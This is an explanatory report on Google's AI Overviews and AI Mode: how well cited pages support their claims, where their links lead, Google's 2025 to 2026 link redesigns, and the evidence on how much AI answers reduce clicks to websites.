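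In the 2026 study, YouTube was the most-cited site, with 5.5% of links, followed by Wikipedia with 4.4%, Facebook and Instagram with 3.7% each, and USA Today with 2.8%. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together accounted for 15% of citations. These three had just under 11% in the 2026 study, with Reddit below 1%, but the samples differ too much to show a trend. Fortune also reported that news organisations received only 5% of links, both in Overviews and in standard results. The 2026 sample was full of sport and current events, which probably explains much of USA Today's share.

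### Whether the linked pages support the answer

Xu and colleagues checked the Overviews against their sources using xAI's language model Grok 4.1 Fast. The model split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims, compared them with the text of the cited pages, and sorted them into five groups.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for best original screenplay, as a cited page reported |
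| Looser support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gave for the 2025 ceremony |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, though one cited page gave 2023 |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, though a cited page described a loop around it without entering orbit |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, a seller that none of the cited pages named |

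The last three groups make up the study's headline figure of 11.0% unsupported claims. The average Overview contained about 13 claims, so between one and two of them were unsupported. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of Overviews and fewer than half the claims in 2.7%.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%. The researchers didn't download posts or videos from social platforms, so a claim that came from a YouTube video could look unsupported. If all the unsupported claims in Overviews that cited these platforms were actually supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims could also look unsupported, because forecasts had often changed by the time the program fetched the cited page. The model's checking seems to have worked well. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of its verdicts, and their final judgement agreed with 98 of them.

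The study's model compared each claim with all the pages cited anywhere in the Overview, so a claim counted as supported even if the supporting page was linked beside a different sentence. The 89% support rate therefore doesn't show how often the link next to a sentence leads to evidence for it. A rate for individual links would be more useful for assessing the February pop-up, which attaches sources to particular statements.

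Even a page that supports a claim can be wrong. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the sources and how faithfully the Overviews reflected them, so choosing better sources wouldn't by itself fix the unsupported claims. Support was high for health, at 94.8% of claims. Google may apply stricter checks to topics where a mistake could hurt someone, but the researchers only inferred this from their results.

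The researchers found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the cited pages. The share was about 60% for sport and 63% for hobbies, but only 28% for health. Health sites aren't necessarily less vulnerable to lost traffic, because many sites without advertisements rely on subscriptions or sales, which also need visitors. Google's sponsored results appeared on 2.2% of the search results pages with an Overview, and none were inside the Overview itself. That share would probably be higher for shopping queries, which were scarce in the sample. The researchers didn't measure whether any of the cited sites lost visitors.

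### Which links open a website

Southern examined the different kinds of link inside AI Overviews in September 2026 and found that they had different destinations. The main kinds in AI Overviews and AI Mode are:

| What the user sees | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| Inline link icon | Websites, usually through a pop-up on desktop or a list on a phone |
| Grouped source cards or a link carousel | Websites |
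| Related articles or "further reading" | Websites |
| News carousel or Top Stories box | Articles on publishers' sites |
| Link with a label for a subscription | The publisher's site |
| Linked word or phrase in some AI Overviews | Another Google search |
| Follow-up question at the bottom of an AI Overview | AI Mode |
| Creator's or publisher's name on a video in AI Mode (a test in October 2026) | A Google profile page |

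The linked words were the first of the links that stay on Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025) reported in April that Google had made them a permanent part of AI Overviews after a test. Google said it had added them to "help people more easily explore topics and discover relevant websites", and compared them to its older "People also search for" suggestions. Users can reach a website through them only after going through another page of Google results. Search Engine Roundtable wrote that they sent a "horrible message". An earlier study that Southern covered found links back to Google in 43% of AI Overviews.

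These links also complicate Google's argument that AI features lead people to search more. If someone reading about weedy lawns clicks the linked word "herbicide" and lands on a new results page, that is another search, but it may be due more to the link's design than to any new interest in lawns.

The follow-up questions attracted attention in September 2026. In *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*, Schwartz (2026) described them as "normal looking links" that open AI Mode. A user who expects a website gets another AI answer, which has its own links but not the ordinary results that were below the Overview.

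The profile links are a milder case. In October, Google began testing links on the names of creators and publishers beside videos in AI Mode. Each link opens a Google page about that creator or publisher, from which users can reach more of its work. A publisher may gain a follower this way, but users need at least one more click to reach its own site.

Search Console has overstated the prominence of some links in AI Overviews. Practical Ecommerce pointed out that the tool's general performance report recorded these links with an average position of 1, the same as the top ordinary result. A site could therefore appear to rank first when its link was the last card in a carousel that few people opened.

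### Redesigns from August 2025 to December 2026

The February pop-up was one of a series of changes to links that began with the AI Mode carousels in August 2025, when Stein made his "north star" remark. The carousels put pictures and headlines in the response itself, while many sources had previously appeared at the side. Stein said embedded links attracted more clicks but gave no figures.

Around the same time, Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* said that AI responses already had "prominent links, visible citation of sources, and in-line attribution", but Google has since announced more prominent links several times. Google also claimed that visitors from AI responses were more engaged and more likely to buy or sign up. Search Engine Journal noted that Google published no data with that claim either.

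Then, in December 2025, Google added the extra inline links and short introductions it had promised for AI Mode. The pop-up and new icons followed in February 2026.

The next large update came in May 2026, when Google announced five features for exploring the web from AI answers. One showed a preview when users hovered over a single inline link, extending February's change, which applied to groups of sources. Another labelled links from news sites the user subscribed to. A third added a "further reading" section linking to pages on "different facets of a topic". Practical Ecommerce saw this section as an opportunity for sites that publish original data and studies.

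Unlike citations, "Further reading" links don't have to support anything in the answer. They offer what the answer left out, so they may give a satisfied reader a better reason to leave Google. Google reported that early testers were more likely to click links with subscription labels, but it didn't say how much more likely or what it had compared those links with. People presumably open articles from newspapers they pay for more readily than articles from other newspapers, even without a label.

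Later in May, Google began extending Preferred Sources to AI answers, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. The feature lets people pick the sites they want to see more often. Google also made a carousel of articles more prominent in AI Overviews and expanded its "Highly Cited" labels, which mark original reporting that other sites have relied on. These labels partly address the newspaper's problem with the ten rewrites, but they work only when Google's systems correctly identify the original.

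*More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced Google's next update on 15 October. AI Overviews and AI Mode would show more inline links and place some of them higher in the response. Related articles would have more noticeable designs, with thumbnails. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that carousels for developing topics would reach more regions and languages.

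For some queries, Google would also show one or two links to what it called the "right web page". Schwartz illustrated this with a screenshot of a search about an airline refund. Even with a good summary, someone needs the airline's own page to claim a refund. These links should work well for airlines, banks and government offices. They offer less to a publisher whose article contains only information, because the AI answer may already have given it.

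Google said the October changes would make exploring the web "simpler, more visual, and more engaging", according to *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Stein had also used the word "engaging" in February, and neither statement came with click figures. Google did report that the number of people using Preferred Sources had grown more than sevenfold. That shows growing interest in choosing sources, but it doesn't measure visits, and the increase means little without the starting number.

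Schwartz asked Google for click data. Google replied that it was still working with website owners to understand "what insights will be most helpful" and would add more measures over time. Schwartz answered that the most helpful measure was clicks, which is also the main measure Google gives its advertisers.

Google added clicks to the Search Console reports less than seven weeks later, on 1 December. The announcement, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), also introduced Favorites, which Google presented as a way for creators, brands and publishers to build an audience. Like Preferred Sources, Favorites is more likely to help sites that people already know than a small gardening site that depends on strangers finding it through search.

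Site owners can now also see their impression share, which Google defines as how often AI responses to a group of related queries linked to the site. If Google produced 1,000 answers about lawn weeds and 120 of them linked to the gardening site, its share would be 12%. The owner could see whether a redesign that added links to AI answers had led to more links to their site. They still couldn't tell how many of the other 880 answers had used the site's advice without linking to it.

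## How much do AI answers reduce visits to websites?

When Google shows an AI Overview, people make about 40% fewer clicks to outside websites than they would without it. That figure comes from a randomised experiment in early 2026, the best evidence so far. Many searches produce no Overview, so Overviews reduced clicks by roughly 15% to 20% across all searches in the experiment. Other published figures range from 5% to 89%, mostly because they measure different things.

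In the invented search about weedy lawns, the gardening site got 98 visits instead of 140, a loss of 30%. If that search normally supplies a tenth of the site's visits and nothing else changes, the site loses 3% of its traffic. The web as a whole might lose less than 3%, or nothing, if people search more often or visit other sites instead. So a large fall in clicks on some searches doesn't necessarily mean a large fall in one site's traffic or in traffic across the web.

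### Clicks on pages with an AI Overview

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that people clicked a link in the AI Overview on 1% of visits to search pages that had one. It used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to be tracked by an app.

| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
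| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Most of the others searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't among the links.

The records contained the addresses people visited, but not what Google had shown them. The researchers ran all 68,879 searches again in April and found an Overview for 18% of them. They counted a click whenever the next address in someone's record matched a link on the new copy of the page. But an Overview that appeared in April may not have been there when people searched in March, and the researchers collected only the first three links in each Overview. If someone clicked a news story that dropped out of the results before April, the method would count that as leaving Google for an unrelated site.

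These problems may help explain why Pew's click rates are so low. Pew found that only 15% of visits to pages without an Overview led to a click on a result, but in the later experiment about half of searches without an Overview led to an outside website. If Pew's method missed clicks equally often on pages with and without an Overview, the ratio between their click rates, 8% and 15%, would still be correct.

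Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. A more basic problem is that Google chooses which searches get an Overview, and it may choose ones where people were already less likely to click. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a statistical model that accounted for each person's habits, the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb.

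The odds of a click were still about half as high when an Overview was present, which would lower a 15% click rate to about 8%. The gap narrowed somewhat for longer queries. These controls are fairly coarse. For example, "How old is Tom Hanks" and "how to choose a mortgage" are both five-word questions with a noun and a verb, but only the second gives most people much reason to open a website. Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that Overviews caused the difference.

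### A randomised experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning who would see Overviews. They recruited US desktop users through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to install a Chrome extension. The extension left Google's pages unchanged for 396 participants. For another 374, it removed every Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It recorded each participant's searches and clicks for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure.

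The paper first appeared in April, and PPC Land reports these results from the June revision:

| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without any such click | 73% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a 39.8% reduction in clicks. This is a net loss, because the count covers clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including the Overview's own links. Agarwal and Sen wrote in a later article that those links produced only about 8% of all clicks. On searches for which Google produced no Overview, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, as they should if the extension affected nothing else.

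Almost all the lost clicks came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. In the April draft, people clicked 0.32 times per search when an Overview came first and 0.60 times when the extension hid it. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. Moving every Overview down the page might not save all those clicks, because Google may use the lower position for different kinds of questions. The effect was clear in searches for information but not in searches to reach a particular site or buy something, although there were far fewer of those.

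Across all searches, with and without Overviews, the April draft reports 0.52 clicks per search for people who saw Overviews and 0.64 for those who didn't, a difference of 19%. The experiment also tested Google's claim that AI features lead people to search more. The group with Overviews averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, about five more than the other group. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, but people vary so much in how often they search that the experiment can't rule out a larger increase.

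Counting clicks per person takes any extra searches into account. Over two weeks, people who saw Overviews made about 51 clicks to outside websites and people who didn't made about 60, so Overviews reduced the total by about 15%. Most of that gap came from searches that triggered an Overview, where people made 16 clicks with Overviews and 23.5 without. The difference on those searches is too large to attribute to chance.

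The experiment left out phones, where most searches happen, and its participants were active desktop users willing to install tracking software for money. Two weeks may also have been too short for people to change how they search.

A third group of 295 people got AI Mode for every search. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people who got ordinary Google pages. Many people in this group dropped out or installed other software to avoid AI Mode, so those who stayed weren't a random sample. The extension also imposed AI Mode on searches for which few people would choose it, such as looking for a familiar site. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which gives a higher click rate than counting each question would.

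### Larger estimates for single links

*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) reports a larger effect for the top ordinary result. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. The company took 300,000 search terms that people use to look for information, half of which had an Overview in December 2025. It compared the top result's desktop CTR with the rate in December 2023, before Overviews existed.

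| CTR of the top ordinary result | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms without an Overview | 7.57% | 3.89% |
| Terms with an Overview by December 2025 | 7.26% | 1.57% |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Without Overviews, the rate in 2025 was 51.4% of the rate in 2023 (3.89 divided by 7.57).
2. If the other terms had followed the same path, their rate would have fallen from 7.26% to 3.73%.
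3. Their actual rate was 1.57%, which is 58% below 3.73%.

Law's calculation attributes to AI Overviews the loss of about 30 of every 100 clicks that a top-ranking page received in December 2023. It implies that 48.6 of the 100 would have disappeared by 2025 even without Overviews, leaving 51.4, but only 21.6 were left. Law suggests that other features that answer questions on Google's own page were responsible for the loss of the 48.6. The calculation therefore doesn't support Law's conclusion that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that a top-ranking page could historically earn.

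The estimate depends on the assumption in the second step, which could be wrong because clicks on the searches that Google chose for Overviews might have been falling faster for other reasons. The estimate is higher than the 34.5% Ahrefs published in April 2025, but the increase doesn't show whether the assumption holds.

The 58% also applies only to the top result. Ahrefs' estimate for the tenth position is 19.4%. In the April draft of the randomised experiment, the top ordinary result got 0.23 clicks per search when the extension hid the Overview and 0.12 when the Overview appeared above it, a fall of 48%. Much of the gap between Ahrefs' 58% and the experiment's 40% therefore comes from measuring one link instead of the whole page.

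The highest figure, 89%, comes from DMG Media's *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, a submission from the publisher of the Daily Mail. The company reported that in UK desktop searches in June and July 2025, a Daily Mail page's click-through rate was 25.23% when it ranked in the top ten and no Overview appeared. The rate was 2.79% when an Overview appeared with a visible Daily Mail link. The drop was 87% on UK phones, 85% on US desktops and 87% on US phones.

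The two groups contain different searches, rather than the same searches before and after Overviews arrived. DMG Media also told the CMA that many regular readers reach its site by typing "Daily Mail" into Google, sometimes with a topic such as "Meghan Markle". These readers nearly always want the Daily Mail. If such searches fall mainly in the group without Overviews, they raise that group's click rate and exaggerate the drop.

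The 89% drop applies only to searches where an Overview appeared, which was the case for nearly 14% of the 5,000 UK search terms in the Daily Mail's tracking data. If Overviews caused the entire drop and every term brought in the same number of readers, the Daily Mail would lose about 12% of its visits from Google.

In the CMA's *Publishers roundtable summary* (2025), another publisher said its click-through rate had fallen by 70% on desktop and 52% on mobile after Overviews became more common in April 2025. This is at least a comparison over time, but it comes from one company's internal data.

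### Traffic to a whole site

Wikipedia is one of the few large sites that outsiders can study in detail, because it publishes monthly counts of how many readers reach each article from search engines. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses these counts to estimate how much Overviews reduced traffic to the site as a whole. The estimated loss was about 15% in an earlier version of the paper and is about 5% in the current version, dated 27 October 2026.

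The study compares English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where Google released Overviews in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in countries that didn't get Overviews by default until 2025. The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with German versions and 530,873 with French ones, and followed them from December 2023 to December 2024.

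| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Search visits to English articles fell to 84.3% of their earlier level, while visits to German articles fell to 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, so English visits were 5.45% lower than they would have been if they had fallen at the German rate. The same comparison with French gives 4.82%. Comparing only English visits before and after Overviews would have meant attributing the whole 15.7% fall to them, even though German visits fell about two-thirds as much.

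This method works only if traffic to the language editions would otherwise have risen and fallen together. Agarwal and Sen object that it can't rule out other events that affected one edition more than another. In the summer of 2024, for example, Germany hosted the European football championship and Paris hosted the Olympics, which may have increased visits to German and French articles.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan repeated their analysis with a false launch date of March 2024 and, as expected, found no significant effect. They also tested how far the editions could drift apart for other reasons before the result disappeared. The result held for drift of up to 40% of the largest change before the launch for German, and 35% for French. That isn't a wide margin, since a month as unusual as the most unusual one before the launch would exceed it.

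The estimate also depends on the comparison language. When the researchers used Japanese articles and ended the analysis before Overviews reached Japan in August 2024, they estimated a loss of 16.53%. They give this result less weight because it covers only a few months and a very different readership. Still, it is three times as large as the other estimates, so the study is stronger evidence that Wikipedia lost visits than it is of the size of the loss.

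The 5% is also an average over many people who never saw an Overview. If US readers had accounted for the whole loss, they would have made about 13% fewer visits. That figure is probably too high, because Overviews reached the UK and some other countries before the end of 2024. Neither figure contradicts the experiment's 40%, because many searches that lead to Wikipedia had no Overview.

A 5% loss at this scale is about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but the researchers estimate that that many page views would earn an ordinary publisher between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month. Overviews cite Wikipedia often, but any visits from those citations didn't make up for the loss.

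Some sites may do better. The researchers mention another study that found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to Overviews. More comments don't necessarily mean more visits, but the result fits Google's argument that readers are moving towards forums.

Individual news sites often began losing traffic before AI answers appeared. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Google launched AI Overviews more than two years into that period.

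### News publishers as a group

The broadest figures for news come from Chartbeat, whose software many publishers use to measure their audiences. Visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the US, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026).

November 2024 was a high starting point because it included a US presidential election. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that the fall since May 2023 was only 21%. Together, the falls since the two dates imply that search traffic was about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. But the election can't explain the whole fall. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports Chartbeat data in which page views from Google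 Search fell by 34% between December 2024, the month after the election, and December 2025.

Overviews probably didn't cause most of this fall. If they cut clicks by 40% where they appear, they would have to appear on about four in five of the searches that used to bring readers to these sites to account for it. Even with Ahrefs' figure of 58%, they would have to appear on more than half. The Reuters Institute says Overviews appear on about 10% of US results pages and that Google has largely kept them off searches about hard news. It expects publishers of weather, TV listings and horoscopes to have lost more traffic. Chatbots, changes to Google's rankings and a quieter news year may all have contributed to the general fall, but Chartbeat's totals don't show how much each contributed.

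Small publishers lost the largest share of their visits from search engines. Over two years, these visits fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, by 47% at medium-sized sites, and by 22% at sites with more than 100,000. Total page views across Chartbeat's network fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year with fewer elections. Some publishers replaced lost search visits with readers who came directly or through apps and email. ChatGPT and other chatbots replaced very few of the lost visits, as they supplied less than 1% of page views from referrals.

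### Google's reply

Google denies that visits to the web as a whole have fallen. In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on Google's blog that total clicks from ordinary results were "relatively stable year-over-year". She attributed this to people searching more and asking longer questions, and to pages with Overviews showing more links. She conceded that people who want to know the date of the next full moon may read the answer and stop, but said that people with many other kinds of question still click through to learn more or buy something.

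Reid also acknowledged that some sites were losing visits while others gained them. According to the post, readers increasingly choose forums, videos, podcasts, first-hand accounts, detailed reviews and original analysis. Reid criticised outside reports of dramatic losses for relying on "flawed methodologies, isolated examples" and falls in traffic that began before Google introduced AI features. Each objection partly applies to one of the figures above: Ahrefs' estimate rests on a debatable assumption, DMG Media's figure covers one publisher, and much of Business Insider's loss came before the AI features. None of the objections applies to the randomised experiment, which began five months after the post.

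Robby Stein repeated the main claim at a Reuters conference in New York in December 2025, saying that "the outbound clicks are largely stable" and that "the pie is growing very, very fast", Cyprus Mail reported. In February 2026 Google told the CMA that it disagreed with claims that recent innovations in Search had harmed publishers.

That month Arun Venkataraman, who had said that total referrals were not down, gave a more specific explanation for the Chartbeat figures. He told the audience in London that visits were going to "more disparate" sources. Tobitt reports him as saying that charts of the decline cover only some publishers or places, and that part of the missing traffic might be going to "emerging news sources". He gave no figures for the sites that had gained.

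Reid also wrote that Google was sending websites slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, meaning clicks after which someone doesn't quickly return to the results page, and that average click quality had risen. The average can rise without any site gaining a reader. Suppose 30 of every 100 visitors return at once, and Overviews keep 20 of those 30 from clicking at all. The share of quality clicks then rises from 70% to 87.5%, but the number stays at 70. Reid's claim that the number had grown is stronger, but Reid gave no figures for it in the post.

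The randomised experiment tested whether Overviews mainly remove worthless visits. The June revision measured how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference between the two groups on any of these measures. The clicks that Overviews prevented therefore seem to have been about as valuable as the rest.

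DMG Media found that readers spent less time on its 100 most-visited articles with Overviews than on its 100 most-visited articles without them, and that more of them left after one page. But the two sets of articles covered different subjects, so the experiment is better evidence. Click quality across Google could still have risen for reasons unrelated to Overviews, such as better rankings.

### Can both sides be right?

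Google's total clicks can stay level while Overviews reduce clicks per search, as long as the number of searches grows quickly enough. The table assumes that an Overview cuts clicks by 40%, and that searches with an Overview would get about as many clicks each as other searches if the Overview were removed, as they did in the experiment.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Fall in average clicks per search | Growth in searches needed to keep total clicks level |
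|---|---|---|
| 18%, as in Pew's data for March 2025 | 7% | 8% |
| 41%, as in the 2026 experiment | 16% | 20% |

Google searches in the UK grew by 50% to 60% from 2017 to 2024, according to the CMA's *Appendix B*. That is 6% to 7% a year, close to the 8% in the first row. Reid's claim in August 2025 is therefore believable even if every Overview was reducing clicks to websites by 40%. At that rate, growth in searches would take about three years to make up the loss in the second row. However, the 41% comes from active US desktop users, and the share across all of Google's users may be much lower. The CMA redacted its comment on how UK searches changed between 2024 and 2025, so outsiders can't check whether growth sped up.

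Google's statements also support part of the publishers' complaint. If people are searching more and total clicks are steady, the average search must lead to fewer website visits.

Overviews could be reducing visits to websites even if clicks are stable. If searches would have grown by 8% anyway, websites would have received about 8% more visits without Overviews, rather than the same number as before. Google's claim that Overviews don't reduce visits would be right only if Overviews caused enough extra searching to make up for the lost clicks. The experiment found no clear sign of extra searching, and people who saw Overviews still made fewer clicks overall.

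The losses at news sites are easier to reconcile with a stable total, because news is only part of the web. If news publishers received a tenth of Google's clicks and lost a third of them, the total would fall by about 3%. A small increase elsewhere would offset that, and Google might call the total "relatively stable" even without one. Reid didn't say in the post which sites counted towards the total, or whether it included clicks to YouTube, which Google owns.

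Venkataraman's explanation needs more evidence. Chartbeat measures only its own customers, so it could easily miss a new local news site or a journalist's newsletter that had gained readers. But among the sites it measures, the smallest lost the largest share of their search traffic, so the visits that large publishers lost don't seem to have gone to small publishers in general. Google already has the data to test the idea, and could publish how many clicks it sends to news sites of different sizes and ages.

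## Do more visible links bring more clicks?

No published evidence shows that the February redesign brought websites more clicks. Google released no results from its tests, and nobody outside the company compared the old and new designs. A widely reported study found that click-through rates recovered in early 2026, but nearly all of the recovery came in January, before the launch. Site owners have been able to see their own clicks from AI answers since December. The early figures vary widely from site to site, and they don't separate the effect of a link's design from other factors.

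### A recovery that began before the redesign

The marketing agency Seer Interactive's study, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), covers 53 brands, 5.47 million search queries and 2.43 billion organic impressions between January 2025 and February 2026. On queries with an AI Overview, the brands' click-through rate fell for most of 2025, reached 1.3% in December, and climbed to 2.4% by February. Seer called this an 85% rebound, though its unrounded figures give 80%. Search Engine Roundtable commented in *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) that Google "may be doing something right".

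| Month | CTR on queries with an Overview | CTR on queries without one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.19% | 2.75% |
| September 2025 | 2.14% | 2.99% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| January 2026 | 2.33% | 3.88% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

The redesign went live on 17 February, so it could have affected at most the last 12 days of this period. The CTR on queries with an Overview rose by 1.02 percentage points in January and by only 0.03 in February. If it stayed at January's level until 16 February and every day had the same number of impressions, the rate for the last 12 days would have been about 2.40%, which is 3% higher than January's. In 2025 the rate often moved by more than 10% from one month to the next, so a change that small can't show whether the redesign had an effect. Google had shown some people the pop-up earlier in tests, but those tests would have had to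 reach a great many users to produce January's jump.

Seer's figure also covers a brand's organic clicks from pages that have an AI Overview, including clicks on its ordinary result, and not just clicks on links in the Overview. Goodwin's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* inaccurately describes it as the click-through rate "on Google's AI Overviews". Many of the impressions belong to brands that had no link in the Overview. The whole recovery could have come from clicks on ordinary results.

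Part of the recovery was probably a general rise in clicks. Between December and February, CTR also rose by 21% on queries without an Overview, which new links in Overviews could hardly have caused. The same proportional rise on queries with an Overview would have taken their CTR from 1.31% to 1.58%, accounting for about a quarter of the recovery.

The season may explain more, because people search for different things in December than in January. Seer's data include only one December, so there is no earlier year to compare. Seer proposed checking whether the higher rates lasted until June, to rule out what it called a "January/February seasonal bounce".

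CTR can also change because impressions change. In Seer's data on informational queries, brands with a link in the Overview got 398,798 clicks in September 2025 and 400,271 in October. Their impressions more than doubled, from 15.8 million to 33.1 million, so their CTR fell from 2.52% to 1.21% even though clicks rose slightly. A drop in impressions would raise CTR if clicks held steady. Seer published rates for January but no click totals, so the recovery doesn't necessarily mean that anyone got more visits.

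Another difficulty is that Seer used the most recent check of each query to decide whether it had an Overview, and applied the result to all 14 months. Some queries that had an Overview at the last check probably had none in January 2025, which may be why that group started the year with the higher CTR. And if Google showed Overviews less often for these queries in January 2026 than in December, their CTR could have risen without any change to the links.

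Seer has given two different months for the lowest click rate. Its September 2025 edition put the low in July, at 0.57%. The new edition gives 1.81% for July and puts the low in December, a discrepancy that Search Engine Roundtable noticed. The earlier edition covered only informational queries from 42 organisations, while the new one includes more brands and adds searches by people who want to buy something. Changing the data tripled July's rate, a bigger change than the whole recovery.

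### Brands with a link and brands without one

Seer also compared brands that had a link in the Overview with brands that didn't. If links attract clicks, brands with one should do better, and on informational queries they did:

| Informational queries in 2025 | Average organic CTR |
|---|---|
| No Overview | 3.35% |
| Overview with a link to the brand | 2.07% |
| Overview without a link to the brand | 0.94% |

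Seer's main finding is that a link brings 120% more clicks per impression. Much of that gap comes from a single account, which supplied 47% of the impressions for brands without a link and had a click-through rate of 0.20%. Seer calculates that excluding this account would raise the rate for brands without a link from 0.94% to about 1.61%. If excluding it made little difference to the rate for brands with a link, their advantage would shrink from 120% to about 29%.

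The advantage also varied over time. In September 2025, brands with a link had 3.9 times the CTR of those without one, but in November they had only 1.2 times.

Even a steady advantage wouldn't show that the link caused it. A gardening site that ranks first for lawn weeds gets more clicks than one that ranks ninth, and Google's systems may also be more likely to cite it. Tracy McDonald, who led Seer Interactive's study, similarly says that brands with more authority and higher click-through rates may simply get cited more often. Goodwin concludes that Overviews send more traffic to the sites they cite, although Seer states that it can't claim causation.

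The pattern was reversed for what Seer calls transactional queries, where Google shows things like maps, job listings or a shopping box. Brands without a link in the Overview had a CTR of 4.17% in January 2025 and 2.15% in December, while brands with a link had about 0.7% and 1.65%. This is probably because the two groups contained different kinds of searches, not because the links drove customers away. The same explanation is just as possible for informational queries.

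Seer compared having a link in the Overview with having none, whereas Google's February change made existing links easier to notice. This evidence therefore doesn't directly show whether the redesign brings more clicks. A larger icon could add very little, even if a site gains a good deal from being in the Overview.

### Google's figures before December

Google had the data to answer the question but released them slowly. On 3 June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate reports on AI answers, which at first went to a limited number of sites and covered only impressions.

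Impressions are a reasonable measure of visibility. If a redesign put more links in front of people, impressions should rise by the same amount whether people clicked the links or ignored them.

The reports also can't be used to compare the new design with the old one, because their data begin on 18 May, three months after the redesign. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* quotes Google's John Mueller confirming that the report hadn't reached every site and would appear only where there was enough data.

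Google gave its first figure for clicks in July. Nick Fox, the senior vice president in charge of Search and related products, wrote on LinkedIn that Google was sending "billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search alone". He was answering the worry that AI would stop people from clicking through to websites. He also repeated an older claim that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks to the web every day.

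Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* pointed out that neither figure came with a baseline or a method. The figures are also too vague to show even roughly what share of clicks comes from AI answers. If "billions" means anything from two to nine billion, AI answers could supply as few as two billion of 63 billion weekly clicks (about 3%) or as many as nine billion of 14 billion (about 64%).

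A weekly total is also weak evidence of whether links had become more effective. AI answers were spreading quickly in 2026, and if twice as many searches produced one, clicks on their links could double even if people were no more likely to click each link. Google would have needed to publish clicks per search, before and after a redesign, to show that the links had improved.

Site owners who wanted their own numbers had to find ways to estimate them. One opted out of Google's AI features and estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks, as Southern reported in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026).

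### How half of sites can do better

When Google added clicks and CTR to the AI reports on 1 December, it said that half of the sites shown daily in its AI features had a higher CTR there than across Search as a whole. Schwartz (2026) quoted this claim in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* and said he chuckles at such statements.

By Google's figure, half of the sites in this group get a higher CTR from AI answers than from Search overall, and the other half get the same or a lower one. The typical site therefore gets roughly the same CTR from both. Google didn't say how much higher or lower the rates were, and it left out sites that appear in AI answers only occasionally.

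Schwartz (2026) collected figures from ten sites and published them the next day in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*. Together the sites had 165 million impressions in AI answers and about 250,000 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.15%, or about one click for every 660 times a link appeared. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%.

One very large site dominates the total. It had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, which makes it possible to work out its CTR separately:

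| Schwartz's sites | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 153 million | 171,000 | 0.11% |
| Other nine together | 12 million | 79,000 | 0.66% |
| All ten | 165 million | 250,000 | 0.15% |

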